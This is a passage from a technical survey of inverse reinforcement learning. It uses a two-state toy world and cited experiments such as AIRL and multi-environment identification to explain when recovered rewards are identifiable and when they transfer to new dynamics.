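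A small change in discount is therefore harmless unless the recovered reward contains large potentials. Demonstrated behaviour does not limit their size, so any limit must come from how the method chooses among rewards that fit the behaviour. For example, the log-policy reward is the true reward shaped with the demonstrator's soft values, which differ by only 1 between A and B. An agent with this reward still heads for B at a discount of 0.9. But because this reward favours the demonstrator's habits, it does not help in an environment where a more patient agent should act differently.

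### Rewards that see the next state

Making rewards depend on the next state protects them against rewiring but exposes them to successor redistribution. In the earlier example, "move" reached B half the time, so rewards of +10 for success and −10 for failure averaged to zero, like the true reward. If "move" starts to succeed 60% of the time, the average becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and the agent gets a bonus for pressing "move" that has nothing to do with what the demonstrator wanted.

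Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any true reward, old dynamics, new dynamics and function L(s, a), some redistributed reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and has expected value L(s, a) in the new environment, for every state and action where the dynamics differ. The rewards for the possible next states must average to the true expected reward under the old probabilities and to L(s, a) under the new ones. Some set of rewards always satisfies both conditions, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

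If the dynamics change a little everywhere, the recovered reward may be any function in the new environment. This result covers any source of information that can be computed from Q-values, including the policies of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators. If the new environment contains states that were never reached in the old one, the reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

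The theorem does not limit the size of the rewards, however. When the success rate moves from 50% to 51%, rewards of +500 and −500 produce an error of 10, while rewards of +10 and −10 produce an error of 0.2. An observer with grounds for bounding the reward can also bound the error from a small change in dynamics.

The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on state and action, redistribution has no effect on it. Transfer can still fail in that case, since the rewired example used such a reward and shaping alone broke transfer.

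### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues proposed the stricter rule that the reward may depend only on the current state. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other, and much of the work on transferable rewards still starts from it.

1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Train the classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. Its estimate that a step came from the demonstrator is D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f is a learned function and π is the current policy.
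3. Score each step with log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). On average, this is f plus the bonus for randomness from the MCE model.
4. Improve the policy on this score with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and go back to step 1.

The loop needs only samples from the environment, so it works when the transition dynamics are unknown. When the policy matches the demonstrator, the classifier cannot distinguish between them and its output D is one half everywhere, so f = log π(a | s). Without further structure, the method therefore recovers the log-policy reward.

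To get something more portable, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g and a potential h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the user keeps g and discards h. In state A of the two-state world, f is −0.47 for the right action and −0.97 for the wrong one. Both actions have the same g and differ only in where they lead, so the gap of 0.5 must equal 0.5 × (h(B) − h(A)). This means h is 1 higher in B than in A. Comparing "stay" in B with "stay" in A then gives g(B) − g(A) = 1, the true difference. An agent with this g presses the right button in the rewired world.

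Fu and colleagues prove that this works if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment links all its states. At the optimum, g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the demonstrator's soft value plus a constant. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. A world where every action by day leads to night, and every action by night leads to day, fails this condition. A demonstrator that prefers daylight can't get more of it there, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. The preference would matter in a world where the agent could move to stay in daylight.

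Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and the recovered reward can depend only on the state and the action. Then the converse also holds, so a recovered reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Fu and colleagues state this converse too broadly. At a fixed discount, shaping that depends on the next state, as in the rewired example, is a counterexample to their version.

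In their main transfer test, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards and used it as the demonstrator. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy for the damaged body on each recovered reward. The comparison included GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps, and GAIL, which trains a similar classifier but keeps only the policy.

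| What controlled the damaged ant | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the state-only GAN-GCL reward | −43.4 |
| Old policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The GAIL policy, which was close to optimal on the intact body, did not move forwards. This is good evidence that a recovered reward can carry over to a changed body when a copied policy does not. But the same learning algorithm did far better with the true reward, so the recovered reward left out much of the task. The demonstrator was also a trained program, and human demonstrations may be less consistent.

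The state-only rule can lower performance even when the environment doesn't change. In Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 for a version whose reward could depend on actions and 1811.2 for the demonstrator.

### Why action-dependent rewards break the method

If g may depend on the action, the split no longer separates the reward from the shaping term. As in the formula of Cao and colleagues, every potential h can be paired with some g(s, a), so the classifier fits equally well whether g is the log-policy reward or the true one.

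Fu and colleagues tested both versions in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after they changed the transition probabilities. The action-dependent version recovered a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on that did only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze where they moved a wall between training and testing, the agent with action-dependent rewards took its old route, which was now blocked.

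Many real preferences concern actions. Buying something costs money and climbing stairs takes effort, whatever state the person is in. Rawat and Rust say this is why economic applications rarely satisfy AIRL's assumptions. They also say the split is only approximate when outcomes are random, because each recorded next state is only one of several possible outcomes. Some later methods use only rewards that don't depend on actions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one, receding-horizon IRL, which learns a state-dependent cost for noisy continuous systems.

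### Fixing the potential with an exit option

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, allow the reward to depend on actions and use an economic assumption to determine the potential. They study readers of serialized fiction, who at each episode weigh the price or the wait against the pleasure of continuing, and can also quit the story for good.

The assumption is that giving up has a reward of zero in every state and leads to a final state whose potential is also zero. For the exit action, the AIRL formula then shrinks to

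f(s, exit) = 0 + γ × 0 − h(s) = −h(s)

Since f is the logarithm of the action probability, h(s) = −log π(exit | s). We can therefore calculate how much readers value the rest of the story from the share who quit at an episode. Suppose that readers can only read or quit, that their discount factor is 0.9, and that 5% quit at one episode and 20% at the next. The potentials are −log 0.05 = 3.00 and −log 0.20 = 1.61. The reward for reading the first episode is then log 0.95 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.50. The reward is uniquely determined, even though it depends on the action.

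This is the reference action from econometrics again, but it is better justified here. Someone who has left a story for good plausibly gets nothing more from it, whereas nothing about "stay" in the two-state world suggests a reward of zero. The assumption could still be wrong. Suppose quitting at a cliffhanger is unpleasant and has a reward of −1. Fewer readers quit there, and the method wrongly attributes this to the rest of the story being worth 1 more than it is. It then overstates the reward for reading on from the cliffhanger by 1 and understates the reward for reading the episode that leads up to it by 0.9. The fit to the data is unchanged, but both errors would affect advice about how to reorder the episodes.

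Lee and colleagues used neural networks to process the text of the chapters and allowed for different types of reader. They then used the recovered rewards to simulate other pricing schemes. According to Rawat and Rust, they concluded that a platform earns more by charging for its most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free, because free access keeps people reading through the dull parts and they go on to buy later episodes.

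### Predictions that do not need the true reward

Some questions about a changed environment have the same answer under every reward that fits the data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, study when this happens. They use "counterfactual" to mean the behaviour or welfare that would follow from a hypothetical change, and a counterfactual is identified if the data determine it. They consider changes to payoffs and to the set of available actions. Their examples are firms entering and leaving a market and farmers choosing how to use land, and in each, the data identify some counterfactuals but not others.

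In the two-state world, suppose a government pays the demonstrator an extra 0.2 for each step in B. Adding this 0.2 to both the true reward and the shaped reward leaves the shaping term between them unchanged. That term still cancels, so both rewards predict the same behaviour. Both also imply the same gain to the demonstrator from the subsidy, although they assign different values to its situation beforehand. The predictions also still match if an action is removed, because the rewards for the remaining actions differ only by shaping.

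A proportional tax, however, makes the two rewards favour different plans. If the government takes 75% of the demonstrator's reward in B, the true reward there falls from 1 to 0.25, and going to B and staying is still the best plan. Applying the same tax to the shaped reward changes the −1 for leaving B to −0.25 but leaves the bonus of 1 for moving out of A unchanged, so the agent now does best by switching between A and B forever. An analyst who had recovered the shaped reward would wrongly predict that the tax drives people out of B.

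*AIRL-Het*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, reports a test of the exit-option method. The developers simulated two types of reader with known rewards in a world with 61 states. They measured regret, the true reward lost by following a policy chosen for the recovered reward. The largest regret for either type was 0.007 after they removed an action, 0.015 after they shifted a reward and 0.119 after they changed the transition dynamics. With perfect data, any reward that fits would pass the first two tests, so only the change in dynamics tests whether the exit option has fixed the potential. The largest regret in that test was about eight times that under the reward shift, even though the simulation was built to satisfy the assumption about exit.

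When the data do not identify a counterfactual, an analyst can still report the range of answers that fit the data. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to compute such ranges for behaviour and for average welfare. The width of the range depends on the analyst's assumptions. For example, an MCE demonstrator's behaviour in the original world is consistent with any probability between 0 and 1 of pressing "stay" in A in the rewired world. If the analyst assumes that the reward in each state is the same for both actions, the probability must be 62%.

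## What extra data or assumptions can single out the reward

An observer who needs a single answer instead of a range has to add something, either more observations or a restriction on the reward.

### The same demonstrator in two environments

The most direct way to add data is to observe the same MCE demonstrator in the rewired world as well. "Stay" in A now leads to B, and under the true reward the demonstrator presses it 62% of the time. The shaped reward from the earlier tables predicts 16%, so an observer who sees 62% can rule it out. Cao and colleagues worked out when observing a demonstrator in two environments rules out every wrong reward.

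Behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to shaping under that environment's dynamics. A reward that fits both environments can therefore differ from the true one only by a change that counts as shaping in both. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the two potentials, this means that for every state and action

γ₁ × (expected Φ₁(s′)) − Φ₁(s) = γ₂ × (expected Φ₂(s′)) − Φ₂(s)

where each side uses the discount and dynamics of its own environment. If the equation forces at least one of the potentials to be constant, the two environments together determine the reward up to an added constant. In the two-state world, with a discount of 0.5 throughout, the two sides are:

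| State | Action | Change allowed by the original world | Change allowed by the rewired world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −0.5Φ₁(A) | 0.5Φ₂(B) − Φ₂(A) |
| A | move | 0.5Φ₁(B) − Φ₁(A) | −0.5Φ₂(A) |
| B | stay | −0.5Φ₁(B) | −0.5Φ₂(B) |
| B | move | 0.5Φ₁(A) − Φ₁(B) | 0.5Φ₂(A) − Φ₂(B) |

The row for staying in B gives Φ₁(B) = Φ₂(B), and the row below it then gives Φ₁(A) = Φ₂(A). Given these equalities, the top row holds only if A and B have the same potential. The only remaining ambiguity is that the same number can be added to every reward, which is harmless.

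A second discount factor can replace the second set of dynamics. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works in a world with n states exactly when the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank n − 1. In the two-state world, "stay" and "move" always lead to opposite states, so the rank is 1, as required. It is harder to find a person who plans with two different discount factors, both known to the observer.

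Rolland and colleagues also turn the general condition into a check that a computer can run. For each action, the check places the two environments' matrices I − γT side by side, where T holds the transition probabilities, and then stacks the resulting blocks over all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and five actions, had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 cells also passed when the two environments differed only in how often the agent slipped.

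In many realistic settings, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for states that include an exogenous variable, which evolves regardless of what the agent does, like the weather. A love of sunshine then has no effect on behaviour, just like the preference for daylight in the earlier example. Customer demand and stock prices are often exogenous too, so the problem affects much of economics.

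Predicting behaviour in a new environment does not require fully identifying the reward, though. If watching a demonstrator in a third environment would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the demonstrations in the first two also gives optimal behaviour in the third. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues found that demonstrators beyond the fourth added no information. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy under a new distribution of winds.

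### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition can be badly misleading when the policies are estimated from finite data.

Their example also has two states, A and B, with a true reward of 1 in B and a discount of 0.9. In one environment, the next state is A with probability 75% whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 25%, except that one action in A raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But the demonstrator's choices hardly matter in either environment, so it chooses almost at random, and the opposite of the true reward fits both records almost perfectly. In a third environment,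 where actions do decide where the agent goes, an agent following this opposite reward loses 4.81 in discounted reward and randomness bonus. For comparison, the most reward an agent could collect there is 10.

The rewards that fit one environment form a flat sheet, made up of the true reward and all its shaped versions. With finite data, the sheet thickens into a slab. If the slabs from two environments cross at a wide angle, they share only a small region around the true reward, but at a narrow angle the shared region extends far from it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with the second principal angle θ between the sheets. (The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward keeps it within either sheet.) If both demonstrators are within some margin of optimal for the recovered reward, the transfer error is at most that margin times a constant, divided by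 sin²(θ/2).

The angle θ between the original and the rewired two-state world is 37°, so the factor 1/sin²(θ/2) is 10. If the rewiring is only a slight fault, so that the buttons in A swap their effects on 5% of presses, the rank condition still holds, but the angle drops to 1.7° and the factor rises to about 4,400. Cao and colleagues had already warned that a nearly degenerate system of equations would make the reward unstable.

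Experiments in a windy grid agree with the theory. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward transferred better to a south wind. The guarantee is far too loose to use. Its constant exceeds a trillion with two actions, a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and α = 1, and nobody has established how much of that is necessary.

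### Choosing the environments

An observer who can choose the environments does not have to rely on chance for a suitable pair. Amin and Singh consider a two-stage experiment in which the experimenter can set the dynamics at will, the demonstrator is optimal and the reward depends only on the state.

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent choose between remaining in its state and switching to the partner. Each choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Repeat with the winners until one state is left, and do the same for the lowest reward.
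2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is close to indifferent.

Each experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states, fewer than 30 environments are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best. The second stage uses a gamble because choices between sure outcomes would reveal only the order of the rewards.

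Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also tested a setting where the experimenter can only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Their algorithm picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. With a single maze, the error never fell below 5.

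*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) extends this to MCE demonstrators and finite samples. The method calculates how strongly behaviour in each environment would respond to the aspects of the reward that the existing data leave most uncertain. It then selects the environment with the largest response for the next demonstration. Early estimates are too poor to guide this choice, so the version with a guarantee begins by cycling through all the environments. After that, its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

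Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 mazes with three goals. When it chose mazes actively from the start, without the opening cycle, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that plain rotation reached with 100. The method often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary cell is better than another.

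They also trained on sets of ten random environments and measured the largest regret over 1,000 environments not used in training. Each method had 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Training environments that differ evenly | Training environments that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Rotation first, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Rotation throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
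| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Active choice helps most when some environments are redundant and others unusual. The bottom two rows show that a learned reward does not always transfer better than a copied policy, since IRL with demonstrations from a single environment did worse than cloning in both columns. Even the best method has four times as much regret in the right-hand column as in the left, because no choice of demonstrations removes the error from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

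### Deadlines

A deadline can help identify the reward, just as a second environment can. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world knows that the task will end after a few steps. On the last step, its action probabilities depend only on the immediate reward, because no later rewards remain. It chooses "stay" and "move" equally often in both states, which shows that the two actions have the same reward. One step earlier, it heads for B 62% of the time. Since only the last step's reward can explain this preference, the observer can calculate that a step in B is worth 1 more than a step in A. The last step also rules out the shaped reward, under which a demonstrator in A would choose "move" 73% of the time.

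Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition for maximum causal entropy (MCE) demonstrators when actions have deterministic outcomes. The condition uses a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. The graph is coverable if, for some number t, the demonstrator can get from a starting node to every node in exactly t steps. If the graph is coverable and the task lasts at least 2t steps, the reward can be identified up to a constant.

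If every node can be reached from every other, a graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, which means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A world that alternates strictly between day and night is not coverable, because all its loops have even length. A single action that keeps the agent in the same state makes such a graph coverable, because it creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

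Random outcomes make the problem harder. If the next state is completely random, a bonus for one state has no effect on behaviour, with or without a deadline. Kim and colleagues left the general case open. Cao and colleagues then showed that conditions like the ones above are sufficient if every state also offers at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. This requirement is hard to meet when an action can have dozens of outcomes.

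The argument also holds only if the reward stays constant over time and the demonstrator plans over the same time horizon that the observer assumes. If a driver speeds up near the end of a trip because being late has become more stressful, the reward has changed during the trip. An observer who assumes a constant reward will mistake the hurry for a fixed preference about roads.

### Restrictions on the reward

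Most observers have one environment and no known deadline, so they have to restrict the reward itself. The state-only rule behind adversarial IRL has the advantage that behaviour can refute it. In the two-state world, a state-only reward makes the demonstrator equally likely to choose B from either state, because the choice is always between the same two destinations. No state-only reward could explain a demonstrator that chose B 62% of the time from A but 80% of the time from B. Cao and colleagues generalise this test to a system of linear equations that has a solution exactly when some state-only reward fits the policy. They also tighten the guarantee of Fu and colleagues, since linked states are not sufficient by themselves. A world with only one action can have linked states, but its agent never makes a choice that could reveal the reward.

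A milder restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues studied a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions. With 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required for identification. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments determined it exactly, including the additive constant. This relies on the list of features being complete.

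Economists' usual restriction is the reference action, also called an anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the single action with a weighted average. The analyst picks weights μ(a | s) and a value g(s) for each state, and requires that

∑ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s), with the sum running over all actions a

An anchor action is the special case with all the weight on one action. For any choice of weights and values, exactly one reward fits the behaviour of an MCE demonstrator (with α = 1), and finding it takes three steps.

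1. Estimate the policy and take its logarithm, which gives the log-policy reward.
2. Subtract g(s), and compute the Q-values of an agent that receives this reward and chooses actions with the probabilities μ.
3. In each state, subtract the μ-weighted average of these Q-values from each of them, and add g(s).

The calculation needs only standard classification and regression tools, but the result is only as good as g. Suppose an analyst of the two-state world has no view about either action and requires the average reward to be zero in both states. The procedure then returns 0.25 for going to B or staying there and −0.25 for the other action in each state. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but in the rewired world an agent with it presses "move" in A forever. The seemingly neutral assumption of equal averages is inconsistent with the one thing the demonstrator cares about, that B is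 better than A. With the correct averages, 0 in A and 1 in B, the same steps return the true reward.

Errors in g also accumulate. The recovered reward differs from the true one by shaping, and the size of the potential in each state is the discounted sum of the errors an agent would encounter from there by following μ. At a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.1 that persists from state to state can build up to a potential of 10. Measurement is a better source for g. If a hospital has a separate record of how patients fared in each state under the same doctors, the average outcome can serve as g, with the doctors' policy as the weights. This works only if the recorded outcome is what the doctors were trying to improve.

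### Rewards that change over time

Some demonstrators change goals during a task. An animal, for example, may explore, then look for water, then go home. If the reward can differ at every step, the observer has one unknown number per state at each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) proposes two ways to choose among the many rewards that could explain the behavior.

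One is to look for the reward that changes least often. Starting from the last step, their algorithm extends a period of constant reward backwards until no single reward can explain the behaviour, and then begins a new period. They prove that this yields the smallest possible number of changes. When they gave it the exact policy of a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid, whose reward changed five times in 50 steps, it found all five changes. With estimated policies, it needed far more data than any animal study could provide:

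| Demonstrations | Changes found, on average (true number: 5) |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

The method never overestimated the number of changes, so with little data it makes an agent look more single-minded than it is. It would also represent a gradual drift as a few sudden jumps.

The other way is to assume that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few fixed patterns, such as "near home" and "near water", in changing proportions. The rewards then form a low-rank matrix, and the algorithm looks for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the behaviour, using a standard approximation to rank. Shehab and colleagues gave it the exact policy from an open grid and used the recovered reward to predict behaviour in a grid with new barriers. The predictions had an average log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward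 and −1.324 for ordinary maximum entropy IRL with a reward that is constant over time. The simulated agent's reward was built from two such patterns, so this shows that the method works when its assumption holds.

### Keeping many rewards in play

An observer who can't justify any of these restrictions can keep all the rewards that fit the behaviour and weight them. Bayesian IRL does this with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards chosen before seeing any behaviour. More data then help distinguish only between rewards that predict different behaviour.

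The two-state world shows the ambiguity that remains when the prior treats the four rewards as independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the observer sees unlimited maximum causal entropy (MCE) behaviour in the original world.

| State | Action | True reward | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −0.3 | 0.55 |
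| A | move | 0 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B | move | 1 | −0.1 | 0.84 |

These standard deviations will never shrink, however long the observer watches. After the rewiring, the posterior gives "stay" a 44% probability of being the better button in A, which fairly reflects what the behaviour has revealed. But expected return depends only on the posterior mean of the reward, so a machine that maximises it will press "move" and never reach B. A cautious designer would have the machine take the uncertainty into account and ask which button is better.

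Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli proposed a related rule in 2025, in which the agent plans with the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible reward set. The bounds are necessary because an unbounded set has no average, and they affect the answer much as a prior does. If the reward in the two-state world depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1, the rewards that make an optimal demonstrator prefer B have their centroid at −1/3 in A and 1/3 in B. An agent with this reward acts correctly in the rewired world because of the state-only restriction. The posterior mean above also averages over rewards, but without that restriction, and an agent that uses it fails there.

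Imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards. In the two-state world, an optimal demonstrator shows only that B is at least as good as A. Suppose the observer also watches someone who never leaves A, and knows that this person loses at most 1.5 in total discounted reward by staying there. With a state-only reward, the loss equals B's reward minus A's, so that difference lies between 0 and 1.5. The optimal demonstrator could not reveal this upper limit. But the observer has to know the size of the loss in the same units as the reward, and someone who can measure that may not need IRL.

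### Checking the conditions on real data

Each of these remedies depends on a condition that real data seldom let us verify. The rank condition, for example, applies to the true dynamics. Estimation errors make almost any two matrices look different, so two identical environments can appear to satisfy it. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix, which measures how close the condition is to failing, to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. For the world with the 5% fault, the observer would have to know the transition matrices to within about 0.03.

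Two environments also allow a partial test of the other assumptions. With n states and k actions, they provide 2n(k − 1) independent action probabilities. A reward known up to a constant has nk − 1 unknowns, which leaves n(k − 2) + 1 equations for testing, or one in the two-state world. If the demonstrator behaves the same in B before and after the rewiring, it must press "stay" in the rewired A either 62% or 38% of the time to satisfy that equation. If it pressed "stay" 50% of the time, at least one assumption would have to be wrong, such as the noise level, the discount factor or the unchanged reward, but the test would not show which.

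The 38% is more worrying, because the observer would also see it if the demonstrator had not noticed the rewiring and kept pressing the old buttons. The data would pass the test, and the only reward that fits both worlds would be the log-policy reward plus a constant. An observer relying on the theorem would then mistake a habit for a preference. This can happen with any number of environments, because the log-policy reward produces the same policy under all dynamics.

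Changing the environment is easy in a simulator, and Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily vary an object's weight or friction. Researchers can't rebuild a city's roads to find out what its drivers want, but Rolland and colleagues suggest using changes that happen anyway, as they constantly do in markets. Such changes help only if people adapt to them while their preferences stay the same, and small changes leave the angle between the environments narrow. The experiments on multiple environments described above all used simulated demonstrators that adapted perfectly. A more convincing test would pay people according to a reward that the experimenters know, change the dynamics, give them time to learn the new dynamics, and check whether the recovered reward predicts what they do in a third environment.

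## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

An observer can mistake a habit or an error for a preference in any environment, because what people do depends not only on what they want but also on what they believe, how far ahead they plan and how often they make mistakes. The behavioural model is the observer's guess about how these factors combine to produce behaviour, and it is misspecified when the demonstrator behaves differently. Models of human demonstrators are always misspecified to some degree.

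### Ordinary ways to misread people

Steinhardt and Evans collected examples of this problem in a 2017 essay. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that people know the opening hours has to find another motive for the trip, such as a fondness for walking. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords seems to be resetting them on purpose if the observer's model doesn't include forgetting. Observers can also be wrong about which actions are available. If a lift is out of order and the observer doesn't know it, everyone in the building seems to prefer the stairs. According to Skalse and Abate, Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that such errors can be catastrophic.

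Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer wants to know how much finishing is worth to her. She puts it off until the last day. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting only delays the paper. After six days, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is therefore very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 to Alice. When she finishes after all, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the only remaining explanation is that her choices were very noisy. A second version of the model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that are close in time. An observer using that version never became confident that Alice didn't care about finishing.

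Checking predictions may not expose such errors. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys the task predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A theory that includes the goal but gets some detail of the plan wrong can easily predict fewer days correctly. A shortcut to the goal would distinguish the two theories, because someone who enjoyed the task would ignore it.

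Even that kind of test can fail. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across many imagined circumstances, but most people who know about addiction would still reject it.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this worry a precise form. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). In the two-state world, at least five pairs fit a demonstrator who always moves out of A and stays in B:

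| Planner | Reward | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | 1 in B, 0 in A | Keep the demonstrator in B |
| Chooses the worst plan | −1 in B, 0 in A | Keep the demonstrator in A |
| Ignores the reward and always acts as observed | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for the other | Have the demonstrator press the same buttons |
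| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for the other | Have the demonstrator press the opposite buttons |

The argument that a preference for simplicity cannot choose correctly among such pairs runs as follows.

1. For any reward and any policy, some planner connects the two, if only the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
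2. More observation does not help. The argument already grants the observer the complete policy, and a planner can specify what the person does in new environments as easily as in old ones.
3. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.
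4. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because anyone who has the pair can obtain the policy by running the planner on the reward. The bottom three pairs in the table consist of the policy and a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest pairs there are.
5. A pair that people would find reasonable contains more than the policy. It has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much, for instance why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Occam's razor therefore favours the degenerate pairs.

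Steps 1 to 4 hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Step 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and within one person over time. It is still the weakest step, because the shortest description of everything a person would do may well include that person's goals, much as the shortest description of a chess program's moves is the program. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

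Occam's razor fails when two explanations are equally simple, though, and the second row of the table guarantees such a tie, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs to the program. Simplicity therefore does not distinguish someone who wants to be in B from someone who hates B and always fails to avoid it. If no reward can be ruled out, a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

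Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of complexity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not eliminate the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the bottom three rows, but not hybrids that use one row in half the states and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The judgement that Bob does not value smoking relies on one, as do the Boltzmann and MCE models, which assume that people mostly succeed in getting what they want.

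Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet against an opponent who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Someone who could see which calculation she made would know what she wanted, if they also knew what its quantities stood for.

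### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an observer can infer rewards under weaker normative assumptions. They simulated twelve demonstrators in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded cells. One demonstrator was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how reliably their moves worked. The other six were noisy versions of these that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

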